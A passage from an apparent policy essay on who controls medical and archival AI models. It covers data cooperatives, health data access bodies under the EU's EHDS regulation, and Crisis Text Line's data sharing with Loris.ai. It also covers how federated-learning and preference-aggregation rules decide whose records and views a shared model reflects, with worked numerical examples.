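Majority rule can also favour the kinds of members already best served. One respondent to the survey asked whether READ-COOP put national archives ahead of small museums and private users. A cooperative could protect minorities by reserving board seats for them, or by requiring each group's separate approval before it trains a shared model. Requiring separate approval would slow decisions, and a group could withhold its approval to extract favours on unrelated matters.

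At the published rates, READ-COOP's annual membership fees in October 2024 would have come to about €38,000, far too little to support a staff of 36. The cooperative depends mainly on subscriptions, purchased credits and large contracts, many of them from customers with no vote. When these customers and the members want different things, the board also has a financial reason to listen to the customers.

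Scale limits what members can control even when they agree. READ-COOP's founders inherited a working system from publicly funded research, and few other groups of archives, patients or farmers could afford to build one. In their 2025 paper, Terras and colleagues wrote that general-purpose language models were a challenge to Transkribus but could not yet match its quality or volume on historical handwriting. These models have since improved greatly. An archive that switches to one of them can keep its vote at READ-COOP, but that vote won't affect the model that transcribes its documents.

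## Access bodies: who approves which uses

Members of a cooperative like READ-COOP can vote on general policy but may never hear about a particular project. An access body approves or refuses each request to use pooled data after asking what the project is for. Its decision can depend on who appointed its members, which rules they apply and whether anyone can overrule them.

### One request, from application to results

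The European Union's 2025 regulation on the European Health Data Space sets out a detailed procedure for the "secondary use" of health records, meaning uses such as research, statistics and training AI rather than treating the patient. For example, a software company might want to train a model that predicts how much each patient will cost hospitals over the next year.

1. The company applies to the access body. It names the people who will use the data, describes the records it needs, and explains how the expected benefit serves a purpose that the law permits. If it wants individual records with codes in place of names, it must explain why anonymous data would not do.
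2. The access body checks that the purpose is permitted, that the company needs the data it has requested, and that its staff have the right expertise. The body normally has three months to decide and can take three more.
3. If the body approves the project, it issues a permit that fixes the purpose, the data, the people and the duration, along with any special conditions. A permit can last up to ten years, and the body can extend it once by up to ten more.
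4. Hospitals send the records to the access body, which makes them available in a secure data environment. Only the people named in the permit can enter, and the system logs what they do.
5. When the company asks to download its results, the access body checks that they contain no personal data. The company must publish its results within 18 months of finishing the work.

Under the ordinary deadlines, the company could wait eight months between submitting a complete application and seeing the data, or 14 months if the access body uses every extension.

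The final check protects privacy but does not cover how a model behaves. If nobody can identify a patient from its weights, a model could pass and still direct help to the wrong people. The access body's main chance to consider whom the model will serve comes before training, when it assesses the model's purpose.

### Whether a cost forecast benefits the public

Under the European rules, research must contribute to public health, health technology assessment or safe, high-quality care. It must also aim to benefit end-users, who include health administrators as well as patients and professionals. The company could therefore argue that its forecasts would help managers staff their wards.

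Suppose the forecasts would save a region €2 million a year, enough to employ 40 nurses at €50,000 each. Hospitals would also use the forecasts to choose patients for an extra-care programme, and 200 seriously ill patients would miss out because little had been spent on their past care. This happened to many Black patients in the American programme that Obermeyer's team studied. Two committee members could accept these figures and still disagree about whether to approve the project. One might decide that 40 more nurses would do more good overall, while the other might refuse any model that passes over sick people because they received too little care before.

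The committee would also have to apply a ban on decisions that are detrimental to a person or group and significantly affect them. Patients left out of a programme they had never joined would be no worse off than before, but they would be worse off than under a programme that ranked people by illness. The regulation does not settle which comparison matters, so the committee has to choose.

Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) offer non-binding advice on such decisions in *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations*. They call public interest a measurable legal test, but acknowledge that the criterion is vague and that people may judge it subjectively. They suggest that citizens and patients could help define it, because their values should guide what counts as the common good.

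Different applicants can also face different tests for the same model. Andacheh and colleagues list an AI system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a possible public-interest use. Only public bodies and those working for them can apply on that ground, and applicants with a public health mandate should get a decision within two months. A company building the same system for itself would normally have to apply on the ground of research or improving care.

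The applicant bears the burden of proof. Andacheh and colleagues tell access bodies to keep asking questions until they have full answers, but the bodies must still rely largely on the applicant's description of the project.

### Cosmos: a council elected by contributors

An elected council of 15 members governs Cosmos, the data pool behind Comet. According to Epic's *Cosmos Governance*, the council oversees the "Rules of the Road" that every health system accepts when it joins. The rules forbid selling the data or using it for advertising or market comparisons, and individual patients' records never leave Epic's secure portal. Users must state what they will do with the data and disclose who funds them, and everything they do in the system is audited.

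Breaking the rules can lead to permanent loss of access. That is a serious threat to a hospital whose researchers rely on Cosmos, but it would matter much less to an organisation that had already got what it wanted.

Hospitals that contribute data probably want the ban on market comparisons because it reassures them that rivals will not use the shared data against them. None of the rules Epic lists would stop a participating health system from training the cost model.

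Epic mentions no seats for patients on the council. Council members may care about patients' interests, but they answer to the organisations that contribute data. A patient who objected to a project would need to persuade one of those organisations to take up the complaint.

### The European Health Data Space: access bodies created by law

The European regulation permits six purposes. Three are reserved for public bodies and those working for them: protecting public or occupational health, policymaking and regulation, and official statistics. The other three are education in health or care, scientific research, and improving the delivery of care. Research explicitly includes product development and the training, testing and evaluation of AI systems, so a company can apply on the same ground as a university.

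The regulation prohibits using the data to make decisions that harm people or discriminate against them, for example by refusing insurance or offering worse loan terms. It also prohibits advertising, developing harmful products such as tobacco, and any use that conflicts with national ethics rules. Andacheh and colleagues stress that the list of permitted purposes is exhaustive, so a use on neither list is also forbidden.

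Each government must designate at least one access body, which can be new or part of an existing public authority. Its staff must act independently and in the public interest. They must cooperate with representatives of patients, hospitals and data users, but the regulation does not guarantee any of these groups a seat or a vote. Patients get more information than Epic promises them, because access bodies must publish the applications they receive, and publish each approval or refusal within 30 working days. Anyone whose rights or interests are harmed can complain to the access body, alone or as part of a group.

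Hospitals lose much of their power to refuse to share records. Once an access body has approved a project, they normally have three months to supply the records, and the body can fine them for each day of delay. Very small organisations are exempt unless national law includes them, and patients can opt out, with some exceptions. A hospital that thought the cost model unfair could complain but could not simply withhold its patients' records. Under the English arrangement Ali describes, by contrast, a GP practice decides what to share.

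The penalties for misuse are also heavier than those at Cosmos. An access body can revoke a permit and exclude the user for up to five years. For a prohibited use of the data, it can impose a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

None of this has been tried yet. Governments have until March 26, 2027, to name their access bodies, and the main rules on secondary use apply from March 26, 2029. Genetic data, clinical trial data and some other categories follow in 2031. Redacción Médica's *Europa aprueba el uso de la identidad digital para unificar los historiales* (2026) reported in September that new rules on digital identity for cross-border medical records will also become binding on March 26, 2029, which is indirect evidence that the timetable still stands.

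### INSIGHT: advice from patients and the public

INSIGHT is a British research hub that holds eye scans and related records from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and University Hospitals Birmingham. The Ophthalmologist's *UK to scale up vision data collection* describes plans to expand the collection from 30 million to 50 million images. Researchers from the NHS, universities and companies can apply to use it.

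The Open Data Institute helped INSIGHT set up a Data Trust Advisory Board to scrutinise how it shares this data. The board consists of patients, members of the public and others who serve in a private capacity, according to HDR UK, the national institute for health data research. INSIGHT's Chief Data Officer reviews applications before passing them to the board, which recommends whether to approve them. According to the consultant Pasquarelli, the board also worked on its own criteria for access, so its members could influence what counted as a good reason for using the data.

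But the board cannot veto a project. According to the University Hospitals Birmingham privacy notice, the two hospital trusts make the final decision and set the terms. Despite its name, the board therefore lacks the powers of the trustees in Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal.

The clearest example of the board's influence is a company's application in about 2021. HDR UK's *INSIGHT eye hub* reports that the hub advised the company on using large amounts of anonymised NHS data for patients' benefit, and that the board's recommendation on the application supplemented this advice. The board therefore had a part in a commercial negotiation, though this is weak evidence that it changed the result.

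Independent advice is useful because the hospitals have a financial interest in approving projects. Moorfields Eye Hospital says INSIGHT generates revenue to cover its costs and to reinvest in the NHS. Board members who serve in a private capacity can consider whether a company's project is worth supporting without having to balance the hub's budget. European access bodies will have less of this incentive because their fees must be proportionate to the cost of making the data available.

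| | Cosmos | European Health Data Space | INSIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A council elected by contributors oversees the rules | A public access body approves each project | Two hospital trusts approve each project |
| Role of patients | No seats mentioned | Access bodies must cooperate with their representatives | They sit on the advisory board |
| Can a hospital keep its records out? | Yes, by not joining | Generally not, once a permit covers them | Yes, the two trusts have the final say |

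*Public governance of medical artificial intelligence research in the UK* (McKay, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports that the committees controlling access to other medical databases often have only one or two lay members, although one has nine and some have none. But the evidence suggests that lay members share responsibility for decisions equally with the experts. INSIGHT's board gives more lay people a voice than these committees usually do, but less power over decisions.

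McKay and colleagues also consider citizens' juries, which usually recruit a cross-section of the public. A jury represents more views than a small committee, but it meets only once, and decision-makers often ignore its conclusions. McKay and colleagues therefore want juries, patient groups and access committees to share what they learn. For example, a jury could discuss when cost forecasts are acceptable, and an access committee could apply its conclusions to later requests.

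### Crisis Text Line and the company it helped to found

A charity's board can act as an access body without being called one. Crisis Text Line is an American non-profit whose volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. It stores the conversations and allowed approved researchers to study them after removing identifying details. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, danah boyd (2022), a technology scholar and founding member of the board, explains how the charity came to share the conversations with a company too.

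Crisis Text Line needed a steady income, and its volunteers had found that their training also helped them at work. The board refused to sell data outright but let the charity's founder, Nancy Lublin, start Loris.ai, a for-profit company that would teach businesses the skills volunteers learned. The charity kept a significant share of the company and the right to a seat on its board.

The board rejected any plan that gave Loris full access to the charity's systems. It approved an agreement like the one for researchers. Loris could use the edited conversations only to build models for training that would improve mental health more broadly. Some board members saw a chance to fund the helpline from dividends or a sale of shares, but boyd voted in favour because fewer people might need a crisis line if more learned to support others.

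Loris later used the data to develop AI that helps customer-service agents understand the mood of a chat, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. An agent could use such a system to treat an upset customer more kindly, or to talk the customer out of asking for a refund. Both uses are much less connected to mental health than the purpose boyd describes.

Politico reported on the arrangement in January 2022. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected that commercial research on such private messages was unethical however carefully the charity edited them. Crisis Text Line had defended the commercial arrangement by quoting the group's 2018 description of the charity as "a model steward of personal data". But *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (The Verge, 2022) quotes the group's reply that its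 praise concerned sharing data with academic researchers and was not based on a technical review.

Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* reports that the arrangement ended within days, on January 31, when Crisis Text Line stopped sharing data with Loris and asked it to delete what it had received. Crisis Text Line's statement, *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, adds that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020, but does not mention models that Loris had already trained. The next day, boyd wrote that the board had been wrong to share the data, and regretted voting to create the company.

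### How far an approved purpose controls a model's values

The argument for controlling models through their purposes starts from the scarcity of medical records, which means a committee can stop a model from being built by refusing access to them. The purpose then guides what the developer trains the model to predict, how the developer measures success and who will use the model. Those choices affect whom the model favours, so a committee that approves only projects meant to benefit patients should get models that put patients first.

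Review by access bodies works best for keeping out uses that nobody on the committee would defend. An insurer that openly asked for records to decide whom to refuse cover would not get a European permit. But each country's access body makes its own decision, so in a borderline case a company that one body refused might still get records from another.

The weakest step is going from a purpose to what the model predicts. Obermeyer's two models, one predicting cost and the other chronic conditions, could both be used to find people who needed extra help, but Black patients made up nearly twice the share of the highest-risk group under the chronic-conditions model. A committee that looked only at the purpose and the data requested would have had no reason to approve one model and refuse the other.

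Asking what the model will predict would solve this problem for simple models. It would help less with a model like Comet, whose users choose what it predicts after training. A committee might approve the model for predicting strokes, and a hospital might later use it to predict expensive admissions.

The European prohibitions may not reach that later use. They apply to data obtained through a permit or an approved request. A hospital that runs a finished model on its own patients uses records it already holds for their care, and Andacheh and colleagues note that the regulation does not affect such processing. The ban on harmful products could cover some models, because it includes products that may harm individuals. But its examples include alcohol, tobacco and weapons, and no access body has yet had to decide whether a model that ranks patients unfairly counts as a harmful product.

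A committee also has to predict how a model will behave before it is trained. Even the developer may not know at that point whether the model will underestimate the needs of people who rarely visit a doctor. The committee can therefore approve an honest application for a model that it would have refused if it had seen the results.

### Testing the model and approving it again

An access body's review of a project need not end when training begins. A European permit can include special conditions, and a user whose permit needs updating must apply for an amendment. The access body can also demand information to check that the user is complying. It could use these powers to approve a project in two stages, first allowing the developer to train the model inside the secure environment and then using test results to decide whether the model can be released.

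For the cost model, the access body could ask the developer to compare patients with the same score and report whether some groups had more chronic illnesses than others. If so, the developer could try a different target before any hospital used the model. The permit could also require a new application if the developer wanted to sell the model for another purpose. Under such a condition, Loris would have had to ask Crisis Text Line's board before moving from training people to building customer-service software.

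McKay and colleagues support a similar approach called learning governance, in which a committee follows what happens after it shares data and uses the lessons in later decisions. Standing committees suit this better than citizens' juries because their members stay long enough to see the results. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* (Clayton, Rose and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls for governance at every step, from choosing which data to collect to ensuring responsible future use. It draws on four large American health datasets designed for AI, whose managers set different rules for access and downloading.

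Conditions are most powerful while the model is still in the secure environment. Revoking a permit after the developer has downloaded the weights stops further work on the data but does not recover the model. A ban of up to five years deters a developer mainly if it still needs new records to update its model. Access bodies that want lasting influence should settle the terms of release before the download. They should also avoid granting ten-year permits by default, since the next scheduled decision might come long after hospitals have begun to rely on the model.

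Someone also has to use the powers an agreement provides. Crisis Text Line had a limited purpose in its contract, a stake in Loris and the right to a seat on the company's board. When Loris asked Lublin to leave that seat, the charity chose not to name a replacement. It was dealing with serious concerns from its staff, so it froze the data agreement and postponed a full review until 2022. Politico published its report before that review led to a decision.

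After testing, the committee also has to revisit its original value judgement with better evidence. If a model gives advice, an access body could require tests on dilemmas like those in VALUEPRISM to see how much weight the model gives to patients' autonomy. It would then have to decide how much is enough. Physicians disagree widely about that, and a committee with one or two lay members would be deciding it for every patient the model later advises.

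## Federated networks: who takes part and how much each one counts

In a federated network, each institution keeps its own records and can decide whether to train on them. The network therefore doesn't need a single access body that can refuse a project on behalf of everyone whose records are in the pool. But the partners share one model, and the aggregation rule determines how much each partner can change it. Their influence also depends on who may join and who designs the model before training starts.

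### How federated averaging weighs each site

In each round of training, the sites train copies of the same model on their own records, and the coordinator combines the copies into the starting model for the next round. The usual aggregation rule is federated averaging, as in the dystrophy study. Each site reports how many records it used, and the coordinator gives it influence in that proportion:

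new model = sum over all sites of (n_k / n) × site k's model

where n_k is the number of records at site k and n is the total. The coordinator applies the formula to each of the model's weights separately. If two sites with 900 and 100 records return values of 0.2 and 0.6 for the same weight, the new value is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24.

In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) used this method to train models that predict the next event in a hospital stay. They had records of 122,251 patients who needed intensive care at three American health systems. Northwestern Medicine supplied 65,756 of these records, Beth Israel Deaconess 34,495 and the University of Chicago 22,000. Weighting by size gives Northwestern about 54% of the influence, Beth Israel 28% and Chicago 18%.

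The rule for weighting health systems also determines how much each group of patients counts. African Americans made up 55% of the Chicago patients, 12% of Northwestern's and 7% of Beth Israel's. They count for about 18% of the average when health systems are weighted by size, but would have counted for about 25% if each system had been weighted equally. Burkhart and colleagues did not try equal weighting, so its effect on the model's predictions is unknown.

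### Three hospitals and three rules

Suppose three hospitals train a model to predict whether patients with a certain illness will get intensive treatment. The large hospital has 80,000 records and treats 70% of these patients intensively. The medium one has 15,000 records and treats 40% intensively, and the small one has 5,000 and treats 20%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the model is a single number, the predicted rate, and that the training penalty is the square of the gap between the prediction and what happened (the squared error). If a hospital trained alone, its model would predict that hospital's own rate.

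Federated averaging gives 0.80 × 70 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 20 = 63%. Copying all the records to one place would give the same answer, since 63,000 of the 100,000 patients had intensive treatment. If each hospital counts equally, the answer is (70 + 40 + 20) / 3, or about 43%. A third rule, which makes the largest error at any hospital as small as possible, gives the midpoint between the highest and lowest figures, 45%.

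| Rule | Shared model predicts | Gap at large hospital | Gap at medium hospital | Gap at small hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by size | 63% | 7 points | 23 points | 43 points |
| Weight equally | 43% | 27 points | 3 points | 23 points |
| Minimise the worst error | 45% | 25 points | 5 points | 25 points |

Each rule is best for a different aim, and nobody can tell from the records which aim is right. Weighting by size gives the smallest total error over all patients, equal weighting gives the smallest average error over hospitals, and the third rule protects whichever hospital the model fits worst.

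The differences matter more if a hospital's software suggests the likelier option. At 63% it would suggest intensive treatment for every such patient, and at 43% or 45% it would suggest the milder option for all of them. The doctors' past decisions are the same in each case, so the aggregation rule alone determines which habit becomes the recommendation. Weighting by size resembles a national popular vote, while equal weighting resembles an assembly where every state has one seat.

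Some of these rules are easier to manipulate than others, as is true of voting rules. If the small hospital's records showed a rate of 0% instead of 20%, the prediction would fall by one percentage point under size weighting, by about seven under equal weighting and by ten under the worst-error rule. Under the worst-error rule, the medium hospital has no influence on the prediction as long as its rate stays between the other two. Size weighting has a different weakness, because the coordinator never sees the records and has to trust each site's count of them.

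### Where the comparison with voting fails

A hospital's rate of intensive treatment, unlike a vote, may not be a choice. The small hospital might treat only 20% of patients intensively because it has few intensive-care beds. Giving it more weight would then spread the effects of that shortage to hospitals that have enough beds. The large hospital's 70% could equally reflect the fees it earns from intensive treatment. The partners can't use an aggregation rule to distinguish considered priorities from constraints, so they have to find out why their rates differ before they decide whose should count.

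Unlike an election, a model can also give different groups different results. If the records distinguish the three hospitals' patients, the model can predict 70% for one group and 20% for another, and no hospital has to compromise. The aggregation rule settles only the disagreements that the model cannot explain from its inputs. A network will have more of these disagreements if it leaves out details such as hospital type or number of beds.

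Federated training also differs from an election, which always produces a valid winner, in that a badly chosen aggregation rule can produce a model that is no use to anyone. Averaging the weights of a large model does not average its answers. Burkhart and colleagues had each site train a complete model alone, then averaged the three models once. The averaged model had a mean AUROC of 0.767 across the sites, below the 0.787 that the separate local models achieved on their own hospitals' patients. Averaging five times during training raised the figure to 0.779, and further rounds added little. FedAdam, a more elaborate rule, did far worse, scoring 0.13 to 0.17 below a model trained on centrally pooled records.

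### Combining preferences instead of records

Networks face the same choice when they train a model on people's opinions of its answers. Two papers by Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki of the University of California, Irvine, compare rules for doing this. The first is *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (December 2025). The second, *APPA* (April 2026), presents a refined method and tests it on more models and more groups.

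Both papers use opinion surveys. One question is whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, too little or about the right amount. The shared model either estimates how a typical group would divide between the options or ranks the options from most to least popular. The coordinator sends the model's answers to every group, where software scores them from 0 to 1 by how well they match that group's views. The groups return only these scores. The coordinator combines them into a single reward and adjusts the model to increase it.

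The team compared several ways to combine the scores. Suppose three groups score an answer at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The average rule gives a reward of 0.7. The minimum rule gives 0.4, and small changes in the first two groups' scores don't affect it. The average rule counts every group equally, whatever its size, so it is the equal-weight rule from the hospital example, not federated averaging.

The team's own rule adapts during training. It keeps a running record, h, of how well the model has served each group, and gives each group a weight proportional to

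exp((1 − h) / 0.1)

With two groups whose records are 0.8 and 0.7, the second gets about 2.7 times the weight of the first, or 73% against 27%. If α_g is a group's weight, r_g its latest score and N the number of groups, the combined reward is

ln[(1 / N) × sum over groups of exp(α_g × r_g)]

An improvement for a neglected group therefore usually raises the reward more than the same improvement for a well-served one. When the groups' scores are close, the method switches back to the plain average.

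The 2025 evaluation used one small language model with about two billion weights. Its 2,554 questions came from the Pew Research Center's international surveys, with each country as one group. Srewa and colleagues concluded that adaptive weighting was the fairest rule, but in their results it often tied with other rules, especially the plain average. The design probably explains some of these ties. Adaptive weighting switched off whenever a fairness index was 0.9 or higher, where 1 means that all groups score an answer equally. On two of the measures that guided training, the model already scored 0.97 and 0.98 before the experiment began, so the adaptive rule may have acted as a plain average for most of training.

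The written discussion is also more favourable to adaptive weighting than the results table is. It says that adaptive weighting had the best score for the worst-served group in one ranking test, at about 0.61. In the table, 0.61 is the average over all groups. The worst-served group scored 0.45 under adaptive weighting and 0.47 under plain averaging.

### What APPA adds

For APPA, the team raised the switching threshold to 0.99, which keeps adaptive weighting active for most of the training. They tested three models with 0.6 billion to 3 billion parameters and added surveys of Americans grouped by religion, income, region and political views.

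The ranking task shows the differences most clearly. With four options, a model earns four of the ten available points for putting the right option first, three for the second place, two for the third and one for the last. A model that got only the favourite right would score 0.4. These are the scores for the worst-served group:

| Survey and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | Adaptive rule (APPA) |
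|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma (2 billion) | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama (3 billion) | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen (0.6 billion) | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The paper's headline result, a gain of up to 28% for the worst-served group, comes from the first row, where APPA scored 0.461 and the average rule scored 0.359. But Gemma had scored 0.434 for its worst-served group before any of this training. Preliminary fine-tuning on the most common answer to each question lowered that score to 0.329, and training with the average rule recovered only part of the loss. APPA's score was about 6% higher than the original model's.

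The gains over averaging were much smaller for the American groups, between 2% and 10%. For two of the three models, the minimum rule helped the worst-served group more than APPA did. The rule is designed to do this, and a network whose only aim is to help its worst-served member might reasonably choose it. But the other groups usually do worse under it. With Llama, the average score across all the American groups was 0.434 under the minimum rule and 0.499 under APPA.

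In the other task, estimating how a group would divide between the options, APPA did best for the worst-served country with all three models. It beat averaging by about 4% with the two larger models and 15% with the smallest. On the American surveys, however, the smallest model had a better average score under the minimum rule (0.823) than under APPA (0.780).

These results are good evidence that the aggregation rule can change whom a model serves, even when the groups' opinions stay the same, but weak evidence that APPA would protect a minority of physicians or archivists, because neither paper used professional data. The models were small and the answers were multiple choice. The groups' "views" were estimates from another model, since no country had answered every question. Srewa and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that the international surveys may be relatively easy to reconcile.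 Disputes over when to detain a patient or stop treatment may be harder to reconcile.

### Who gets into the network

The aggregation rule can weigh only the sites that take part, and taking part is difficult. The best account of the difficulties comes from the Nordic–Baltic Federated Health Data Network, which ran from 2022 to 2025 with nine institutions in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia. The partners wanted to train language models on clinical notes in several languages to find patients with medical implants and detect harmful drug reactions.

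Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), two of the project's members, report in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* that the human side was harder than the software. Setting up firewalls took weeks, but agreeing on a code of conduct took months. In workshops, the partners discovered that even "data quality" meant different things to clinicians, lawyers and computer scientists. Every site needed staff who could run the training, fix faults and check the results, whereas a central system might need one engineer.

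Some sites in a federated network may have a single graphics processor and others a large cluster. Peltonen and Chomutare warn that the well-resourced sites may dominate, and that federated networks will "concentrate power among already-powerful institutions" unless somebody intervenes. Their article is a commentary based on experience and does not measure how much influence each partner had, but the warning is plausible. A site with more computing power can propose larger models that its partners struggle to run, and a site with more engineers will find it easier to lead projects.

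If every member of a federated network had to meet the same standard, only rich institutions could join. Peltonen and Chomutare propose different tiers of membership instead. Full partners would bring technical, clinical and legal expertise as well as data, contributing partners would take on selected tasks with support, and specialist partners would supply something specific, such as a single dataset. A tier designed to help small hospitals take part could also become a reason to give them less say. The partners would negotiate their own roles and responsibilities, so a small hospital should find out whether its tier affects its vote as well as its workload.

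*Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration* (Fenoglio, Nieroda and colleagues, 2026) shows how unequal membership of a federated network could be. The software it describes checks each request against the participant's permissions, then allows or denies it and keeps a signed record. In a simulation with public images of bowel tissue, hospitals A and B had only 10% of the cancer-related images between them. Hospital C had the other 90% and joined as a "sponsored contributor", which could help train the model but had no right to use it.

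Adding hospital C raised the model's recall on the cancer-related images from 50.2% to 67.4%, and recall on the other images barely changed. When hospital C tried to use the finished model, the software blocked it. The team presents this separation between contributing to a model and using it as an advantage, because a network can accept a new contributor without giving it all the rights of a member. That could suit a hospital that wants to support one project without further obligations, but it would be a bad arrangement for a hospital whose patients needed the model. Software alone may not enforce the ban, since in ordinary federated averaging every site receives a copy of the model in each round.

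In its guide to federated learning, Boutros recommends a regular audit that would catch this kind of imbalance. The audit compares the model's accuracy across sites and flags sites that contribute rare cases but get poor results in return. Training stops if the gaps between sites exceed a limit the partners set in advance.

### Who decides in the Cancer AI Alliance

The Cancer AI Alliance has fewer inequalities of this kind because all its members are wealthy. Its members are four leading American cancer centres: Fred Hutch in Seattle, Dana-Farber in Boston, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance* (2024) describes the alliance's role as "enabling", in that it supplies the centres with computing infrastructure.

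A steering committee represents the centres in the Cancer AI Alliance. Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK) says its two representatives are its chief of computational oncology and its chief research informatics officer. The alliance lists a Johns Hopkins professor of oncology among the other members. In their accounts of the alliance, neither MSK nor Dana-Farber mentions a seat for patients or explains how the committee votes.

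Each centre leads two of the eight pilot projects, so the four have equal shares of the agenda however many patients they treat. The alliance could still weight the centres by size when it combines their models. Members of a network should check both how it chooses its questions and how it weights their contributions, because the two can follow different principles.

The centre that leads a project has influence that the aggregation rule does not capture. One of Fred Hutch's projects concerns cancer that has spread to the bones, which happens in up to half of patients whose cancer spreads. Early radiation can prevent fractures and spinal damage, but there are too many patients to treat them all, so the model is meant to identify those at highest risk. The researchers choose the model's structure by comparing designs on Fred Hutch's own data, then send it to the other centres. Each centre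 trains the model on about 70% of its data and tests it on the rest.

Fred Hutch chooses the structure before the other three centres' records have any influence. That structure may include what the model predicts and which information it uses. For example, a model that predicts fractures could favour different patients from one that predicts time in hospital. If another centre disagreed with the choice, its records could adjust the model's predictions but not change which outcome it predicts.

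The funders also have some presence in the agenda, since one of the eight places went to a backer's product. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is one of the alliance's seven technology partners, and Fred Hutch's other project uses data from about 30,000 lung cancer patients to test an Ai2 tool that turns a researcher's question into analysis code. This may still be a worthwhile experiment.

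When it launched in October 2025, the alliance planned to add more cancer centres over the following year. It still had four in April 2026, according to The ASCO Post's *AI As Collaborator in Cancer Research and in Clinical Care*. In that article, Dana-Farber's Eliezer Van Allen says it would be "unacceptable" to develop AI on narrow patient populations. Adding members would help, but it could not help patients whom no member site treats.

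### A network run by a public funder

The US government's National Cancer Institute (NCI) has built a network in which the funder has a larger role. NCI's *Federated Learning* describes a first pilot with a university in Oregon and a children's hospital in Philadelphia. In 2025 the institute tested connections with centres in Hawaii, Florida and North Carolina. In 2026 it is funding four centres, in Florida, North Carolina, South Carolina and Texas, to improve how doctors match cancer patients with clinical trials.

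Public money can bring in centres that could not attract $40 million from technology companies. It also gives NCI influence over who takes part and which projects go ahead. A centre that disagrees with the network's priorities may have to argue with the body that pays for its work, whereas a centre in the alliance can argue with three peers. NCI wants the network to support itself eventually from its own revenue. That would make the members less dependent on NCI but give them a reason to prefer projects that bring in money.

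| | Nordic–Baltic network | Cancer AI Alliance | NCI's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine institutions in five countries | Four leading US cancer centres | Four US centres funded in 2026 |
| Main support | Nordic Innovation, a public funder | Seven technology partners | The US government |
| Shared governance | A code of conduct | A steering committee | Two agreements, with bylaws in progress |

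NCI is more open than the alliance about its paperwork. The institute and its sites have been working on a member agreement and a transactional agreement to set the network's rules and procedures, and are still writing bylaws that will describe the committees. NCI is also preparing a "model card" for each model, a short document that records the model's purpose, the data it needs, how the network protects privacy and how members measure performance. Adding the aggregation rule and each site's share of the total weight to the card would help a hospital see whose practice the model mostly reflects.

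### Whether local records give a site local control

Supporters of federated networks often argue that an institution that keeps its data also keeps control. It does keep control of the data, since a hospital can refuse to join, decline a particular project, leave out some of its records or disconnect. A hospital that has copied its records into a central pool has less direct control over later uses, because it has to rely on a contract.

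The claim is much weaker for the model. In the example of the three hospitals, the small one has 5% of the weight under federated averaging. If it left because it disliked the prediction of 63%, the other two would get a model that predicts 65%, which is even further from the small hospital's practice. If the large hospital left, the prediction would drop to 35%. Both have the same right to leave, but the partners would worry only if the large hospital threatened to.

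The aggregation rule also changes this balance. Under equal weighting or the worst-error rule, the small hospital's departure would raise the prediction to 55%, enough to reverse the software's suggestion. The medium hospital, which treats 40% of patients intensively, would therefore have good reason to persuade the small one to stay.

Size is only one source of bargaining power. In the simulation by Fenoglio and colleagues, Hospital C held most of the cancer images, so its partners would have lost a great deal without it. A small hospital that specialises in a rare disease could be in the same position in a real network. Such a hospital should negotiate before training begins, as the trustee of a data trust should.

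Federated training may also give such a hospital less influence than its rare cases deserve. Boutros points out that if each site sees an event only once or twice, federated training cannot collect those cases into a larger set, as a central pool could. Each local copy of the model learns little from one or two examples, and averaging the copies does not correct this.

A written federation agreement can give small members more protection than the right to leave. Boutros recommends that it cover:

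- each institution's role under data protection law
- who may see the code, the descriptions of the data and the models
- how a committee will handle requests for access, with deadlines
- what happens when a patient withdraws consent or an institution leaves
- how to report problems and respond if a site sends corrupted updates

The partners also need to settle who owns the model, which Peltonen and Chomutare describe as unresolved for networks that cross borders. To control the model's priorities, the agreement should name the aggregation rule and require a vote to change it. It should also state who chooses the prediction target and let each site see test results for its own patients. Without these terms, a coordinator could switch from weighting hospitals equally to weighting them by size as a technical improvement, and the small hospitals might never know their influence had shrunk.

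### Adapting the shared model at each site

The best reply to these worries is that no site has to use the shared model as it is, because each hospital can keep training it on its own records after the last round. If the small hospital did so for long enough, the model's prediction for its patients would move from 63% back towards 20%. The network would supply general knowledge about the disease, and each hospital would set its own priorities.

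Burkhart and colleagues cite earlier research in which a Stanford model, after further training on local data, quickly matched the best local models at hospitals in Boston and Toronto. They recommend that a hospital with little data start from a shared model and rely more on its own records as they accumulate. NCI's current project takes this approach further. Each of the four centres fine-tunes a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for MedGemma, Google's medical language model. The network then combines the adapters and leaves the much larger base model unchanged. The centres control the adapters but inherit whatever priorities MedGemma already had.

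Burkhart and colleagues' main results also show that large hospitals can often do without the network. At all three health systems, a federated model was about as accurate as one trained on the system's own complete records, or slightly worse. Local training generally became competitive after several thousand examples. A hospital with 20,000 patients can therefore take, adapt or ignore the shared model, which strengthens its position in any negotiation.

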